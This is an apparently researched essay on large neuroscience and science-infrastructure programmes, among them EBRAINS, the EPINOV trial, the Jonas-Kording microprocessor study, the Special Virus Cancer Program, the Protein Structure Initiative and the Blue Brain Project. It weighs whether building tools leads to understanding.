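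By August 2023 the trial had recruited all 356 patients at 11 French hospitals, Scientific American reported (Pipa and colleagues list 13 hospitals and still give the number of patients as an expected figure). In July 2024 the panel thought the results were months away, but after a session on the trial at its 2025 summit, EBRAINS said that the evaluation phase should end by late 2026, with the analysis in Marseille to follow. No published result had appeared by early December 2026.

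At that session Huifang Wang, who works with Jirsa, presented two patients' cases. In one, the model suggested that removing a smaller piece of brain could have stopped the seizures. EBRAINS described the preliminary results as a sign that neurotechnology was beginning to transform epilepsy care, but two cases are too few to support that claim. Even if the trial succeeds, hospitals will have to wait for further clinical tests of the commercial version, which the company VB-Tech is developing.

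Jirsa told Scientific American that he could not have done this work outside EBRAINS. That claim needs some qualification, because the trial began in 2019 and the Human Brain Project joined its platforms together as EBRAINS only in the phase that started in 2020. The underlying simulation software, The Virtual Brain, is older than both. The project did support the work for years and linked the software to its high-resolution atlas, so it deserves more of the credit than EBRAINS does. Jirsa hopes to share the trial's brain scans through EBRAINS.

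Pipa and colleagues called this kind of personalised modelling an "unforeseen but pivotal advancement". If they are right that nobody foresaw it, EPINOV is a good argument for infrastructure, because the people who build infrastructure often can't predict its best use. But it is an argument for funding the next infrastructure only if the trial shows that patients do better.

### "I see bits of the brain"

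The project's critics were much less impressed. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," Frégnac told Scientific American in 2023. He acknowledged some very astute applications, but saw nobody connecting the brain's different scales or tackling the big problems. Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist at Göttingen who left after signing the 2014 protest letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a project lasting more than ten years, but did not see one. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who had never belonged to the project, said that "basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain," and that the project had no list of the most important and reasonable questions to address.

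Although their verdicts differ, these three and the Commission's panel agree on many of the facts. Pipa and colleagues found that the early research on cognition had produced "no major breakthroughs". They called the work on brain-inspired AI fragmented and said that few of its products had reached EBRAINS. They also thought that the project had only partly connected its robots to its brain research, and that its virtual brains could not yet represent meaningful processes such as cognition. They concluded that understanding the human brain remained as formidable a challenge as it was in 2013. Jirsa, who sat on the project's board, said that the robotics group still had "zero link" to the group doing clinical work.

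The panel and the critics judged the project by different criteria. The panel asked whether it had built a shared infrastructure, supported good research and helped European industry. On industry, the panel could point to 12 start-ups and 12 granted patents, although only eight of the 155 partners were small or medium-sized companies. The critics asked whether neuroscientists now had a better account of how the brain works as a whole, and EBRAINS can meet the panel's criteria without contributing to that.

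The critics judged the project against a goal it had set itself. Under the EU grant that began in 2016, after its reform, the project still promised to develop "a unified multi-level understanding of the brain" and ultimately to imitate the brain's computing abilities, according to CORDIS. It was therefore fair to ask in 2023 what had become of that promise. The panel's narrower objective was also fair to use, since it had been in the project's documents from the start, but the panel chose the part of the promise that the project had kept.

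Wolf's demand for a breakthrough is probably too strict, since nobody can schedule one. John Ngai, who runs the American BRAIN Initiative, thought that the turn to EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool, and he defended gathering data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. His own programme is similar, so he has an interest in defending this approach.

Hansel's objection is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on how the science turned out. The project's leaders could have listed reasonable questions in 2013, and doing so would have helped them build a better platform, since engineers need to know what their users want to find out. After the reforms, the project focused on a few brain functions, and the panel thought its research on cognition improved as a result.

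Neither side could say what the same money would have achieved as ordinary research grants. That comparison matters more to a funder than either measure, but nobody has a good way to make it.

### Paying for the platform after 2023

EBRAINS was added to the European infrastructure roadmap in 2021, two years before the project's funding ended. ESFRI, the forum that draws up the roadmap, says in its *RI Portfolio* catalogue that newly listed infrastructures are still in preparation and that it expects them to move to implementation within ten years. A listing marks an infrastructure as strategically important for governments but does not fund it. According to CORDIS, the plan was for the countries hosting a branch of EBRAINS to cover most of its costs, making long-term commitments once it was fully in operation.

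Those commitments were not in place a few months before the ten-year Flagship ended. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the call for applications in June, after negotiating with the project, and the second application succeeded. Had it failed, the platform would have had to rely on private money and whatever individual countries chose to give.

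The new project, EBRAINS 2.0, began in January 2024 and was to run until 2026. Its €38 million comes to a little under €13 million a year, compared with an average of about €41 million a year from the EU during the Human Brain Project. The earlier money also paid for a great deal of research, so the platform's own budget may not have fallen by two-thirds. But EBRAINS 2.0 has to do more than keep the platform running. Its aims include a new standard for brain atlases and further work on digital twins, personalised models of the kind that EPINOV tests.

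In 2026 the Commission opened another €32 million call to operate and improve EBRAINS's services. It covers all of the winners' costs, and applications closed on 16 June, according to reflecta's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research for health and brain inspired*. The work also includes AI tools to help users find data, analyse it and build models. This support is generous for a platform that was supposed to be funded mainly with national money by the time it was fully running, but the grant is temporary.

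EBRAINS's legal form is also temporary. According to its *Built for Brain Breakthroughs*, EBRAINS was a non-profit association under Belgian law in 2026. Member contributions and EU projects fund its central office and eleven national nodes, which are groups of institutions that provide services in their own countries. An 18-month project called IMPLEMENT is now preparing to turn the association into a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a body through which several countries can run a digital service together. EBRAINS says the purpose is to move from "project-by-project funding" to something stable. Amunts and colleagues had hoped for much the same in 2016.

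A consortium would give governments a proper way to share the costs, but it couldn't make them pay. Countries that host nodes may be willing to fund their own institutions but much less willing to fund the central catalogue, which everybody uses. This problem is common with shared infrastructure, and the new financial plan will have to address it.

Other income is uncertain. Academic researchers can use EBRAINS for free, while companies need a specific agreement. Pipa and colleagues wanted EBRAINS to attract more private investment, but warned that its tools had too many software licences for a consistent commercial strategy and that the platform still needed to become easier to use. EBRAINS has also joined the European Partnership for Brain Health, a ten-year programme that began in January 2026 with a planned budget of about €500 million. EBRAINS reports that it joined as an associate partner,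 contributing expertise in digital infrastructure, which does not guarantee it a share of the budget.

Governments deciding whether to commit long-term will want to know who uses the platform now. The Commission reported more than 10,000 users in 2024, and EBRAINS's *Europe's Digital Infrastructure for Brain Research* reports thousands of registered users. Registration is an even weaker measure than the one the panel doubted, because people seldom close accounts they no longer use. The number of outside researchers who use EBRAINS in a typical month, with a list of what they have published from it, would make a much better case for continuing to fund it.

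## Do better tools lead to understanding?

Even a reliable count of EBRAINS users would not show whether it helps them understand the brain. Both brain programmes assume that better tools lead to understanding, and the history of neuroscience gives this some support. But in 2017 two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip. Although they had complete data and could alter any part of the chip, their results fell far short of explaining how it works.

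### Do tools or ideas drive revolutions?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described revolutions as changes of ideas. Scientists work within a shared framework until too many results don't fit it, and then a new framework replaces it. Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) instead told the history of particle physics through its instruments, such as the cloud and bubble chambers that made particle tracks visible.

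The physicist Freeman Dyson contrasted the two accounts in a 2012 essay in *Science*. He argued that tools drive scientific revolutions as much as ideas do, or even more, according to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*. By his earlier count, tools had driven about twenty revolutions in 500 years and concepts only seven. Still, in a remark collected by Quotewise, he called both accounts true but incomplete, because science needs new concepts as well as new tools.

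This history supports the planners of the brain programmes less than it seems to, because historians write about the instruments that changed a field and seldom about those that worked well and changed nothing. A funder deciding whether to build a probe needs to know how often a good tool leads to an important discovery. That rate may be low even if most revolutions began with a tool, and it can't be calculated from a list of successes.

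The philosopher John Bickle made the argument about neuroscience in *Revolutions in Neuroscience* (2016), which named four revolutions of the previous 60 years: recording from single neurons in living animals, altering individual genes in mammals, imaging the working human brain, and optogenetics. He argued that each came from a new experimental tool and had little to do with the clash of frameworks Kuhn described.

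Bickle also described the "motivating problem" that came before each tool, something researchers already wanted to find out but could not with the tools they had. In the 1980s, for example, many neuroscientists suspected that animals learn by strengthening synapses in a process called long-term potentiation. In 1989 Richard Morris gave rats a drug that blocks this process, and they had trouble learning where a platform was hidden under cloudy water. But the drug might have disturbed their brains in some other way. In 1992 Alcino Silva and colleagues bred mice without one gene. The mice's synapses passed signals normally but mostly could not be strengthened, and the mice had the same trouble finding the platform.

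This is a good example of a tool leading to understanding, but Bickle defines a revolution more broadly, as any development that sets off a lot of new work. Bickle noted that publications on optogenetics had risen from roughly 100 a year in 2010 to nearly 900 in the first half of 2015. Those figures show that researchers adopted the tool quickly, but don't measure what they learned with it.

### Optogenetics and the memory of a cage

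Neuroscientists knew what they wanted from optogenetics before it existed. To find out what a particular kind of neuron does, they needed to switch it on or off in a living animal without affecting its neighbours. Drugs spread to other cells, and electrodes are little help when the target cells are scattered among other types. In 1999 Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after helping to discover the structure of DNA, suggested controlling neurons with light. *Francis Crick's Legacy for Neuroscience* reports that he also brought together molecular biologists and neuroscientists at the Salk Institute that year and urged them to develop methods for identifying, observing and manipulating circuits.

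Microbes such as algae make light-sensitive proteins, but researchers expected these to carry only tiny currents in a neuron. The neuron would therefore need a lot of the protein, which might harm it, and strong light, which would have to reach deep inside the brain. Karl Deisseroth's laboratory at Stanford used a virus to carry the gene for the protein into the brain, attached to a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on only in the chosen type of cell. The laboratory delivered the light through an optical fibre.

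In 2007 the team used this method on mouse neurons that produce hypocretin, a signalling molecule. Flashes of light made sleeping mice wake sooner when they came more than five times a second, but not when they came once a second. A drug that blocks one of the hypocretin receptors removed the effect. Together, these results let the team say which cells helped to wake the mice, roughly how fast they had to fire and which molecule carried the signal.

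Memory researchers thought that an animal stores a memory in the cells that were most active when the memory formed. To support this, they needed to show that these cells are active when the animal remembers, that blocking them impairs the memory, and that switching them on brings it back. They agreed that they needed the last kind of evidence, but had no tool precise enough to get it.

In 2012, Susumu Tonegawa's group engineered mice so that only the brain cells most active during a chosen period would become sensitive to light. The researchers chose the period when the mice received a foot shock in a particular cage. They then put the mice in a different cage, where they had never been shocked, and switched on the light. The mice froze, a sign of fear. The next year, the group labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless cage, then switched those cells on while shocking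 the mice somewhere else. When the mice returned to the harmless cage, they froze there too. The group concluded that it had given them a false memory.

These experiments showed that reactivating a small group of cells in the hippocampus can be enough to bring back a fear. They did not show how the cells represent a cage or how the rest of the brain turns their activity into freezing. Bickle also mentions a warning from 2015 that suddenly switching neurons on or off can disturb circuits downstream, so a change in behaviour may not reveal what the altered cells normally do. Even so, optogenetics let researchers answer a question they had been unable to answer without it.

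### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), Konrad Kording predicted that new molecular tools would make it much easier to get data from the brain, and that interpreting the data would then become the main difficulty. Six years later, he and Eric Jonas tested how well neuroscientists could interpret data if they had as much as they wanted.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and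 recorded the state of every transistor while each game started up. Their "processor activity map" was as complete as the record that the Brain Activity Map's advocates had wanted from a brain.

Jonas and Kording chose the chip because engineers already understand it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. Engineers can explain each step down to the individual transistors, so Jonas and Kording knew what a satisfying answer would look like.

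Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording copied this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors in this way made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.)

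Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, and none is specific to one game. A neuroscientist who found those 186 transistors might still conclude that some are for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders. But the list of games that fail without a given transistor would probably change if somebody tried other games.

The other analyses went much the same way.

| What Jonas and Kording did | What they found | Why it fell short |
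|---|---|---|
| Sorted transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed tuned to particular brightnesses | The examples they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Looked for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | Very simple interactions had produced the pattern |
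| Averaged the activity in small regions | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Tested whether activity in one region predicted later activity in another | Some real influences between parts of the chip | They missed others, including an obvious one |
| Reduced all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns matching the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

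Many of these results are accurate descriptions, but Jonas and Kording complained that together they don't reveal the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions, or the registers and adders that perform it. The results also looked surprisingly like those that neuroscientists get from real brains, which is troubling because nobody has an engineer's diagram of the brain to check the brain results against.

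### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains differ from processors. Brains evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. A typical neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor, and far more of a brain works in parallel. Brain areas may also be more specialised, in which case it would make more sense to study what their cells respond to.

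But other differences should have made the chip easier to understand. Its transistors are all alike and behave predictably, there are only a few thousand of them, and the researchers could record and alter every one. A method that fails on chips could still work on brains, but somebody would have to explain why. Until somebody does, the Donkey Kong transistors are a good reason to doubt similar claims about neurons, even if they don't prove any particular claim wrong.

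The test was also a little unfair to neuroscientists. Jonas and Kording described it as a check on the naive use of these methods, and they mostly applied each method once. After getting a list of 186 transistors, a good laboratory would try a fourth game, see the list change and drop the idea.

The recording tools can't have been at fault, because nothing was missing from the recordings. Jonas and Kording thought it would have helped to have experiments that isolate a single computation, for instance by controlling exactly which code the chip runs. They also wanted better theory, since somebody who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them, and methods of analysis that search for a hierarchy of parts within parts.

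The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that enough data will explain the brain, but much weaker evidence against building tools. The simulation it examined could not have existed without the wiring map. A way to make a brain perform one computation at a time, if anyone could build one, would also be a tool.

### Starting from behaviour

A month after the chip study, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that the study had gone wrong before the analysis began. Jonas and Kording had recorded ten seconds of a machine starting up, with nobody playing the games and no hypothesis about what the machine needed to do. Krakauer and colleagues thought that even a better analysis of a complete record of a full game would not have led to understanding. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the game's figures move,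 how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip produces this behavior.

This is good advice for studying an animal, whose brain evolved along with its behaviour, but it is doubtful for this chip. The 6502 is a general-purpose processor that runs Donkey Kong only because somebody wrote the program. Careful study of the game would reveal a lot about the program, but perhaps very little about how the chip fetches and decodes instructions for every program.

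Krakauer and colleagues' examples from animals are more convincing. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how an animal could locate a sound in the dark from the tiny difference in when it reaches each ear. Signals from the ears would travel along nerve fibres that delay them by different amounts, and each cell in a row would respond only when both signals reached it together. The position of the responding cell would show where the sound came from. Decades later, researchers looked for this arrangement in barn owls and largely found it. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that any amount of recording and anatomy would have produced such a rich explanation without the theory.

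Jeffress's theory was roughly right for owls but wrong for gerbils, which locate sounds by a different method. The tools were necessary because researchers could not have learned this from the theory or from watching the animals turn their heads.

Another example is the slow movement of people with Parkinson's disease. Doctors knew that a shortage of the signalling molecule dopamine causes the slowness, but not why. Experiments on how patients move suggested that they had lost some of their unconscious motivation to move quickly. Researchers then identified cells in the mouse striatum whose activity matched the vigour of the animal's movements. When they suppressed those cells with optogenetics, the mice moved less vigorously. Krakauer and colleagues accepted the mouse experiment, but argued that researchers could fully interpret it only because of the earlier work with patients.

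They objected to the order in which neuroscientists usually work, and to Bickle's view that molecular biology should be the model for understanding the brain. They suspected that technique-driven neuroscience was a case of answering an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. Krakauer was blunter in Pocket's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*, complaining that "people think technology + big data + machine learning = science". Most psychologists probably thought the paper's message was obvious, while neuroscientists started arguing about it at once, according to Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*

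Defenders of tools can reasonably answer that newer instruments let researchers change a molecule and follow the effects on circuits and behaviour within a single study, as *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism* points out. This makes it easier to include behaviour properly in an experiment, though researchers still have to choose a behaviour worth studying.

### Data on an industrial scale

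In *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience* (2017), Yves Frégnac made a similar criticism of whole programmes, including the BRAIN Initiative and the Human Brain Project. He complained of an "overflow of data without definite strategies to convert it into knowledge" (quoted in Le Blog de Ben-Ari's *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master*, 2017). He also thought breakthroughs came more often from unpredictable breaks with existing work than from industrial methods.

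In the summary of a French version of *"Big Data" and Industrialisation of Neurosciences*, Frégnac (2018) warned that political and economic promises would inflate a "techno-science" bubble at the expense of smaller projects testing a variety of theories. He wanted neuroscientists to identify exactly what was holding them back before they industrialised anything. He also called for new tools designed to handle the brain's complexity.

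Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, gave an example of what even a complete record of spikes would miss. Different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can make a neuron produce the same spikes, and a neuron that other cells are actively silencing can look just like one at rest. Recording ten times as many spikes would not help a laboratory tell these cases apart.

That example is stronger than his general contrast between fast technology and slow theory, which is hard to measure. Wiegert, Spehr and Hanganu-Opatz (2023), in *Systems neuroscience*, looked back on the same period and judged that technology had greatly advanced the understanding of brain function. Both judgements may be fair, because neuroscientists have explained a good deal about particular circuits, while Frégnac was asking how neural activity gives rise to thought.

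His point that breakthroughs are unpredictable counts against planning them with a theory as well as against big programmes. If nobody can predict where the next one will come from, it may be sensible to equip a lot of laboratories and wait. His advice to find the bottleneck first is harder to dispute.

### A simulated fish

In February 2026, three researchers at Google repeated the basic idea of the chip study on a simulated zebrafish larva, because they thought chips differed too much from living tissue (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*). The simulation includes the fish's body, the water and a circuit of 36 neural units that makes the fish swim and turn with moving stripes, as real larvae do. The researchers knew every connection in the circuit because it was simulated.

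The researchers asked an AI system to write and keep improving programs that predict the activity of the simulated fish's circuit. The programs learned from three patterns of moving stripes, and the researchers kept a fourth back. On the familiar patterns, the best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of leading forecasting methods. Its predictions became much worse on the fourth pattern because it had learned a shortcut that worked only for the first three. When the researchers examined how the program's units influenced each other, they found that it relied on connections the simulated fish does not have and largely missed the real ones.

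The researchers then gave the system a list of which units were connected, but not how strong the connections were or whether they excited or inhibited. The best program from this search recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition. Its error in describing the connections was more than thirty times smaller, and it performed far better on the unfamiliar stripes. The researchers had also described the circuit's layers and what its inputs did, so the wiring alone does not explain the improvement.

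They also tested the true circuit without giving it data on what the fish could see. Its predictions were worse than a crude guess based on average past activity, so ranking models by the accuracy of such predictions would have meant rejecting the correct one. This is a reason not to treat prediction as proof of understanding, and it supports Partha Mitra's view that spikes mean little without the wiring and the stimuli.

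The study is encouraging for people who build wiring maps, but Lueckmann and colleagues counted recovering the connections and their effects as success, which is a lower standard than Jonas and Kording's. Jonas and Kording knew every connection on the chip and exactly how a transistor behaves, and they still lacked a way to get from there to an explanation. Recovering connections and their effects comes closer to understanding in a circuit of 36 units with known roles than it would in a whole brain. Lueckmann and colleagues also had complete data, free of the noise in real recordings. They proposed repeating the test on a real larva whose brain activity is already in a public benchmark, once its wiring diagram came out.

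### When a tool has produced understanding

In the cases that worked best, researchers had a question before they had the tool, and they knew which result would count against their answer. If the mice had ignored the light in the new cage, that would have been evidence against the idea that those cells held the memory. The tool also had to target what the question was about. Morris's drug did not quite do this, which is why the mice without the gene were so useful.

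Tonegawa's group benefited greatly from having a behaviour that researchers could measure and interpret independently of the cells. Freezing was already an accepted sign of fear, so the group did not have to guess what effect its light had. With a behaviour that was harder to interpret, the same experiment might have shown only that the cells mattered in some way.

An explanation must also hold in situations other than the one that suggested it. The AI-written program failed this test when the stripes changed, and the idea of "Donkey Kong transistors" would probably fail it if a few more games were tried. The 2014 panel's test for theories also checks this, by altering a circuit and seeing whether the prediction holds.

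Exploratory tools are a partial exception, since the makers of the cell atlas could find the striatum's six zones without a prediction to guide them. But explaining such a discovery still depends on the same conditions.

A programme can finish an excellent probe or atlas without meeting any of these conditions, which depend mostly on how people use the tool. Funders can still help by paying for theory and behavioural experiments while engineers are building the tools, and by requiring a plan for using the data, as NIH did in its August 2026 call.

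## What happened when other programmes turned to tools?

The brain programmes' best tools are only a few years old, so it is too early to know what they will lead to. Supporters of tool-building often argue that its largest benefits come decades later, in forms nobody planned. Three other programmes show how far that argument holds. One searched for viruses that cause human cancer, one determined the shapes of proteins in bulk, and one, led by Henry Markram in Switzerland, tried to simulate a brain.

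### A vaccine against an unknown virus

In the 1950s researchers found several viruses that cause leukaemia in mice, and the polio vaccine showed how quickly a well-funded campaign could defeat a viral disease. In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) began a programme to find a human leukaemia virus and make a vaccine against it. The NCI later widened the search to all cancers and renamed the programme the Special Virus Cancer Program.

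Scientists did not agree that human cancer viruses existed. The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that NCI was "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". Carl Baker, who led the programme, argued that cancer killed too many people for NCI to wait for agreement. NCI used planning methods from the Defense Department and NASA to prepare for every stage from discovering a virus to mass-producing a vaccine. It relied mostly on contracts, which specify the work, instead of grants for scientists' own ideas.

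Small laboratories could hardly join the search for human cancer viruses, because isolating and growing candidate viruses was expensive. NCI therefore paid for facilities that produced viruses in bulk and shipped them around the country (Scheffler, 2019, *The Search for Cancer Viruses*). These supplies were originally meant to help develop a vaccine. But researchers found no human cancer virus, so the supplies and the research they supported became the programme's main results.

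In 1974 a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder reviewed the programme, which was spending $42 million a year on 131 contracts. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, Zinder's committee found that the people who reviewed contracts usually held contracts themselves, and until the previous June had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own. It also found that the programme's targets had become "fuzzy" while its funding grew, and that the programme seemed to have become "an end in itself".

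Zinder's committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers and that NCI was spending a suitable amount on studying them. It wanted NCI to end all the existing contracts over three years and let anyone compete for new ones, but to keep supplying standardised viruses, cells, animals and reagents. It also wanted scientists outside the programme to have access to these supplies, because good scientists could not get some reagents simply because they were not in it. Forty years later, critics of the Human Brain Project took much the same position when they attacked the simulation but defended the shared tools.

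NCI replied to a complaint about quality and direction by saying that its contracts supported about 600 professionals and 230 trainees and had produced 1,183 publications in a year. These counts were a poor answer to the complaint. The Cancer History Project has republished the reply. The programme ended in 1978 without a vaccine.

MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* puts NCI's spending on cancer viruses at more than $6.5 billion over 15 years, in 2017 dollars, which is more than the Human Genome Project cost. That total presumably includes grants and NCI's own laboratories, because the contracts alone can't account for it. The $42 million a year spent on contracts in the early 1970s is about $250 million in 2017 dollars, and 15 years at that rate would come to less than $4 billion.

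### Where the reagents went

When the programme began, many laboratory cell lines were contaminated, and some were from the wrong species. Baker recalled supposedly human cells that turned out to be animal cells, and the reverse. NCI paid people to standardise the cell lines, work out how to freeze and thaw them reliably, and breed healthy research animals. One contract tested which warning symbol people would remember best, and the winner is now the standard biohazard sign.

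These supplies mattered most to Robert Gallo's laboratory at NCI, which was looking for a human retrovirus. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA and uses an enzyme, reverse transcriptase, to copy them into DNA inside a cell. In the early 1970s many laboratories reported human retroviruses, but all the reports were wrong, according to *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses* (Vahlne, 2009). The laboratories had picked up animal viruses that contaminated their cultures, or had mistaken a normal human enzyme for the viral one, and scientists began to joke about "human rumor viruses".

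Anyone who claimed to have found a real human retrovirus had to rule out every known animal virus. Gallo reported the first one, HTLV-I, in 1980. In *Interview of Dr. Robert Gallo* (Baker, 1995), he estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the reagents in the first few papers came from the virus programme. But the work also depended on growing human T cells, a kind of white blood cell, in the laboratory. Gallo's group could do this because it had accidentally discovered interleukin-2, a protein that makes T cells multiply. Gallo said that discovery did not come from the programme.

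HTLV-I causes a rare leukaemia best known from parts of Japan. The programme's original aim was to find a human leukaemia virus, and its supplies helped to do so two years after it closed.

The connection to HIV is less direct. In 1983 a group at the Pasteur Institute isolated the virus from a patient with swollen lymph nodes, an early sign of AIDS. The group grew the patient's cells by Gallo's method and used antibodies and infected cells from Gallo's laboratory to check that the virus was not HTLV-I. Vahlne concludes that the group could not have found HIV without Gallo's earlier work. This may overstate the case, because Vahlne was arguing that the Nobel committee had been wrong to leave Gallo out, but the group's paper did acknowledge the materials from Gallo's laboratory.

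The programme's most celebrated legacy is the discovery of oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer when activated. *Cancer Genes* (Vogt, 2026) describes how researchers found the first one in Rous sarcoma virus, which gives chickens tumours. Some descendants of this virus have shorter genomes and no longer cause tumours. Researchers used reverse transcriptase to copy the tumour-causing version into DNA, then removed everything that matched the harmless version. The remaining DNA served as a probe for the missing gene, *src*. When they tried the probe on DNA from ordinary cells, they found *src* there too.

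The virus had picked up the gene from an animal it infected, which meant that cells already carry genes that can make them cancerous. NCI had been looking for an infection to vaccinate against, but this discovery suggested that many cancers need no infection. Later research on oncogenes led to drugs such as Gleevec, for one kind of leukaemia, and Herceptin, for breast cancer.

### How much of the credit historians accept

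Scheffler and Aviles (2022) make the strongest case for the programme in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*. They argue that the programme's own research and organisation led directly to the oncogene theory, which replaced the programme's premise, and that the theory was not a clean break made by outsiders.

The historian Pnina Abir-Am is more doubtful. In *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause*, a review of Scheffler's book, Abir-Am (2020) finds that the case for the programme rests mainly on oncogenes. Scheffler also credits the programme with preparing the country for AIDS and laying a foundation for the Human Genome Project, but Abir-Am thinks the book mentions these claims without developing them. Abir-Am also points out that the money might have paid for other things, such as better clinical treatment or research on environmental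 causes of cancer.

Vogt, a virologist who worked on these viruses, emphasises other origins. Research on Rous sarcoma virus began in 1910, more than fifty years before the programme. Scientists adapted the key laboratory test from one for viruses that infect bacteria. Luck also played a part, because Rous sarcoma virus is the only known retrovirus that carries an oncogene and can still reproduce without a helper virus. Several later oncogenes came from tumours found over two days at a Los Angeles poultry plant.

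The discovery of reverse transcriptase shows how hard it is to divide the credit. Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered the enzyme independently in 1970. Gallo thought the programme's reagents had led directly to Baltimore's discovery but perhaps not to Temin's. If Temin's discovery didn't depend on the reagents, scientists would have had the enzyme in the same year without them.

Much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in how the programme is judged. Baker, who interviewed Gallo, had directed NCI and was defending his own programme. Baker writes in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that James Watson, who complained in 1982 of an "unfair public misconception" that the programme had failed, sat on NCI's advisory board. Even so, the claim about reagents is convincing, because Gallo could say which experiments needed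 them and why. The claim that the programme sped up work on oncogenes is plausible, though nobody knows by how much. The link to the genome project is little more than a suggestion.

### Seven thousand proteins

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and laboratories usually work out that shape by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. In 2000 NIH launched the Protein Structure Initiative to do this in bulk. Its long-range goal was to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences. Its centres would determine the structures of representative proteins from many families, and computers would then use them to model related proteins.

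NIH planned to spend $600 million over ten years on the Protein Structure Initiative. The first five years cost $270 million and produced 1,200 structures, according to Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*. That is $225,000 per structure, although much of the money went into developing faster methods. Over 15 years the programme added nearly 7,000 structures to the public archive and produced more than 20 million computer models, according to its Structural Biology Knowledgebase. At $600 million, each structure would have cost about $86,000, but the programme ran five years longer than planned, so it probably cost well over $600 million.

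Biologists complained that the centres were solving structures that few people needed. The centres chose many proteins because they differed from those with known structures, and often nobody was studying them. In the early years, scientists cited papers from traditional structural biology significantly more often than the centres' papers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the centres, because representative structures were meant to help model related proteins, but a biologist with an urgent question about one protein had little use for the structures of many others. In 2010 NIH began a third phase that paired the centres with biologists who had specific questions. It closed the programme in 2015, and the knowledgebase shut two years later.

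The programme's reputation has improved because of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that scientists have maintained since 1971. The history *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* calls this kind of prediction the archive's most widely appreciated benefit.

The archive held 120,057 entries in July 2016, according to RCSB PDB's *Annual Report* (2016), so the initiative had contributed just under 6 percent of them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released up to April 2018, when the archive was larger and the initiative's share was probably nearer 5 percent.

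This percentage understates the initiative's contribution. The archive holds many versions of the same popular proteins, while the initiative looked for unfamiliar ones, and a system learning to predict shapes gains more from a new shape than from another copy of an old one. The programme's faster methods also helped other laboratories to add structures. Even so, at least nine-tenths of AlphaFold's training examples came from elsewhere, and the system would probably have succeeded without the initiative's structures.

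AlphaFold largely achieved what the Protein Structure Initiative had set out to do, by a method its planners had not proposed. They had expected to cover most proteins by solving the structure of one representative of each family. AlphaFold instead learned general patterns from the whole archive of solved structures, including those that thousands of ordinary laboratories had solved for their own reasons. Preserving the archive's data costs only about 1 percent as much as determining the structures.

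### Blue Brain after the funding ended

Markram's Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024, a year after the Human Brain Project. It employed more than 350 people over its lifetime, according to its *Press Resources*.

The Blue Brain Project's managers made their goal easier to reach as the end approached. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* gives the aim as a model of the whole mouse brain, not the human brain that Markram had once promised, and defines success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to building one semi-automatically. On its website, the project now says it completed its mission by developing all the main algorithms for building digital copies of the brain. A team can finish an algorithm that puts neurons in the right places without showing that the resulting model works like a real brain.

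The project did leave a lot behind. Its staff announced the release of more than 260 software repositories, over 5,000 digital reconstructions of neurons and a petabyte of data. Blue Brain Project (2024) invited neuroscientists to try these resources at a conference that October. The staff also released large models of parts of the rat hippocampus and cortex. According to Blue Brain Project's *News and Press Releases*, four papers describe these models and six more report what researchers learned from using them.

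In March 2025 the Open Brain Institute (2025) opened as a non-profit to keep the software available. Its online "virtual laboratories" let researchers build and run simulations with Blue Brain's 18 million lines of code. The AI company inait, which Markram founded, says it relies on the institute for access to digital brains.

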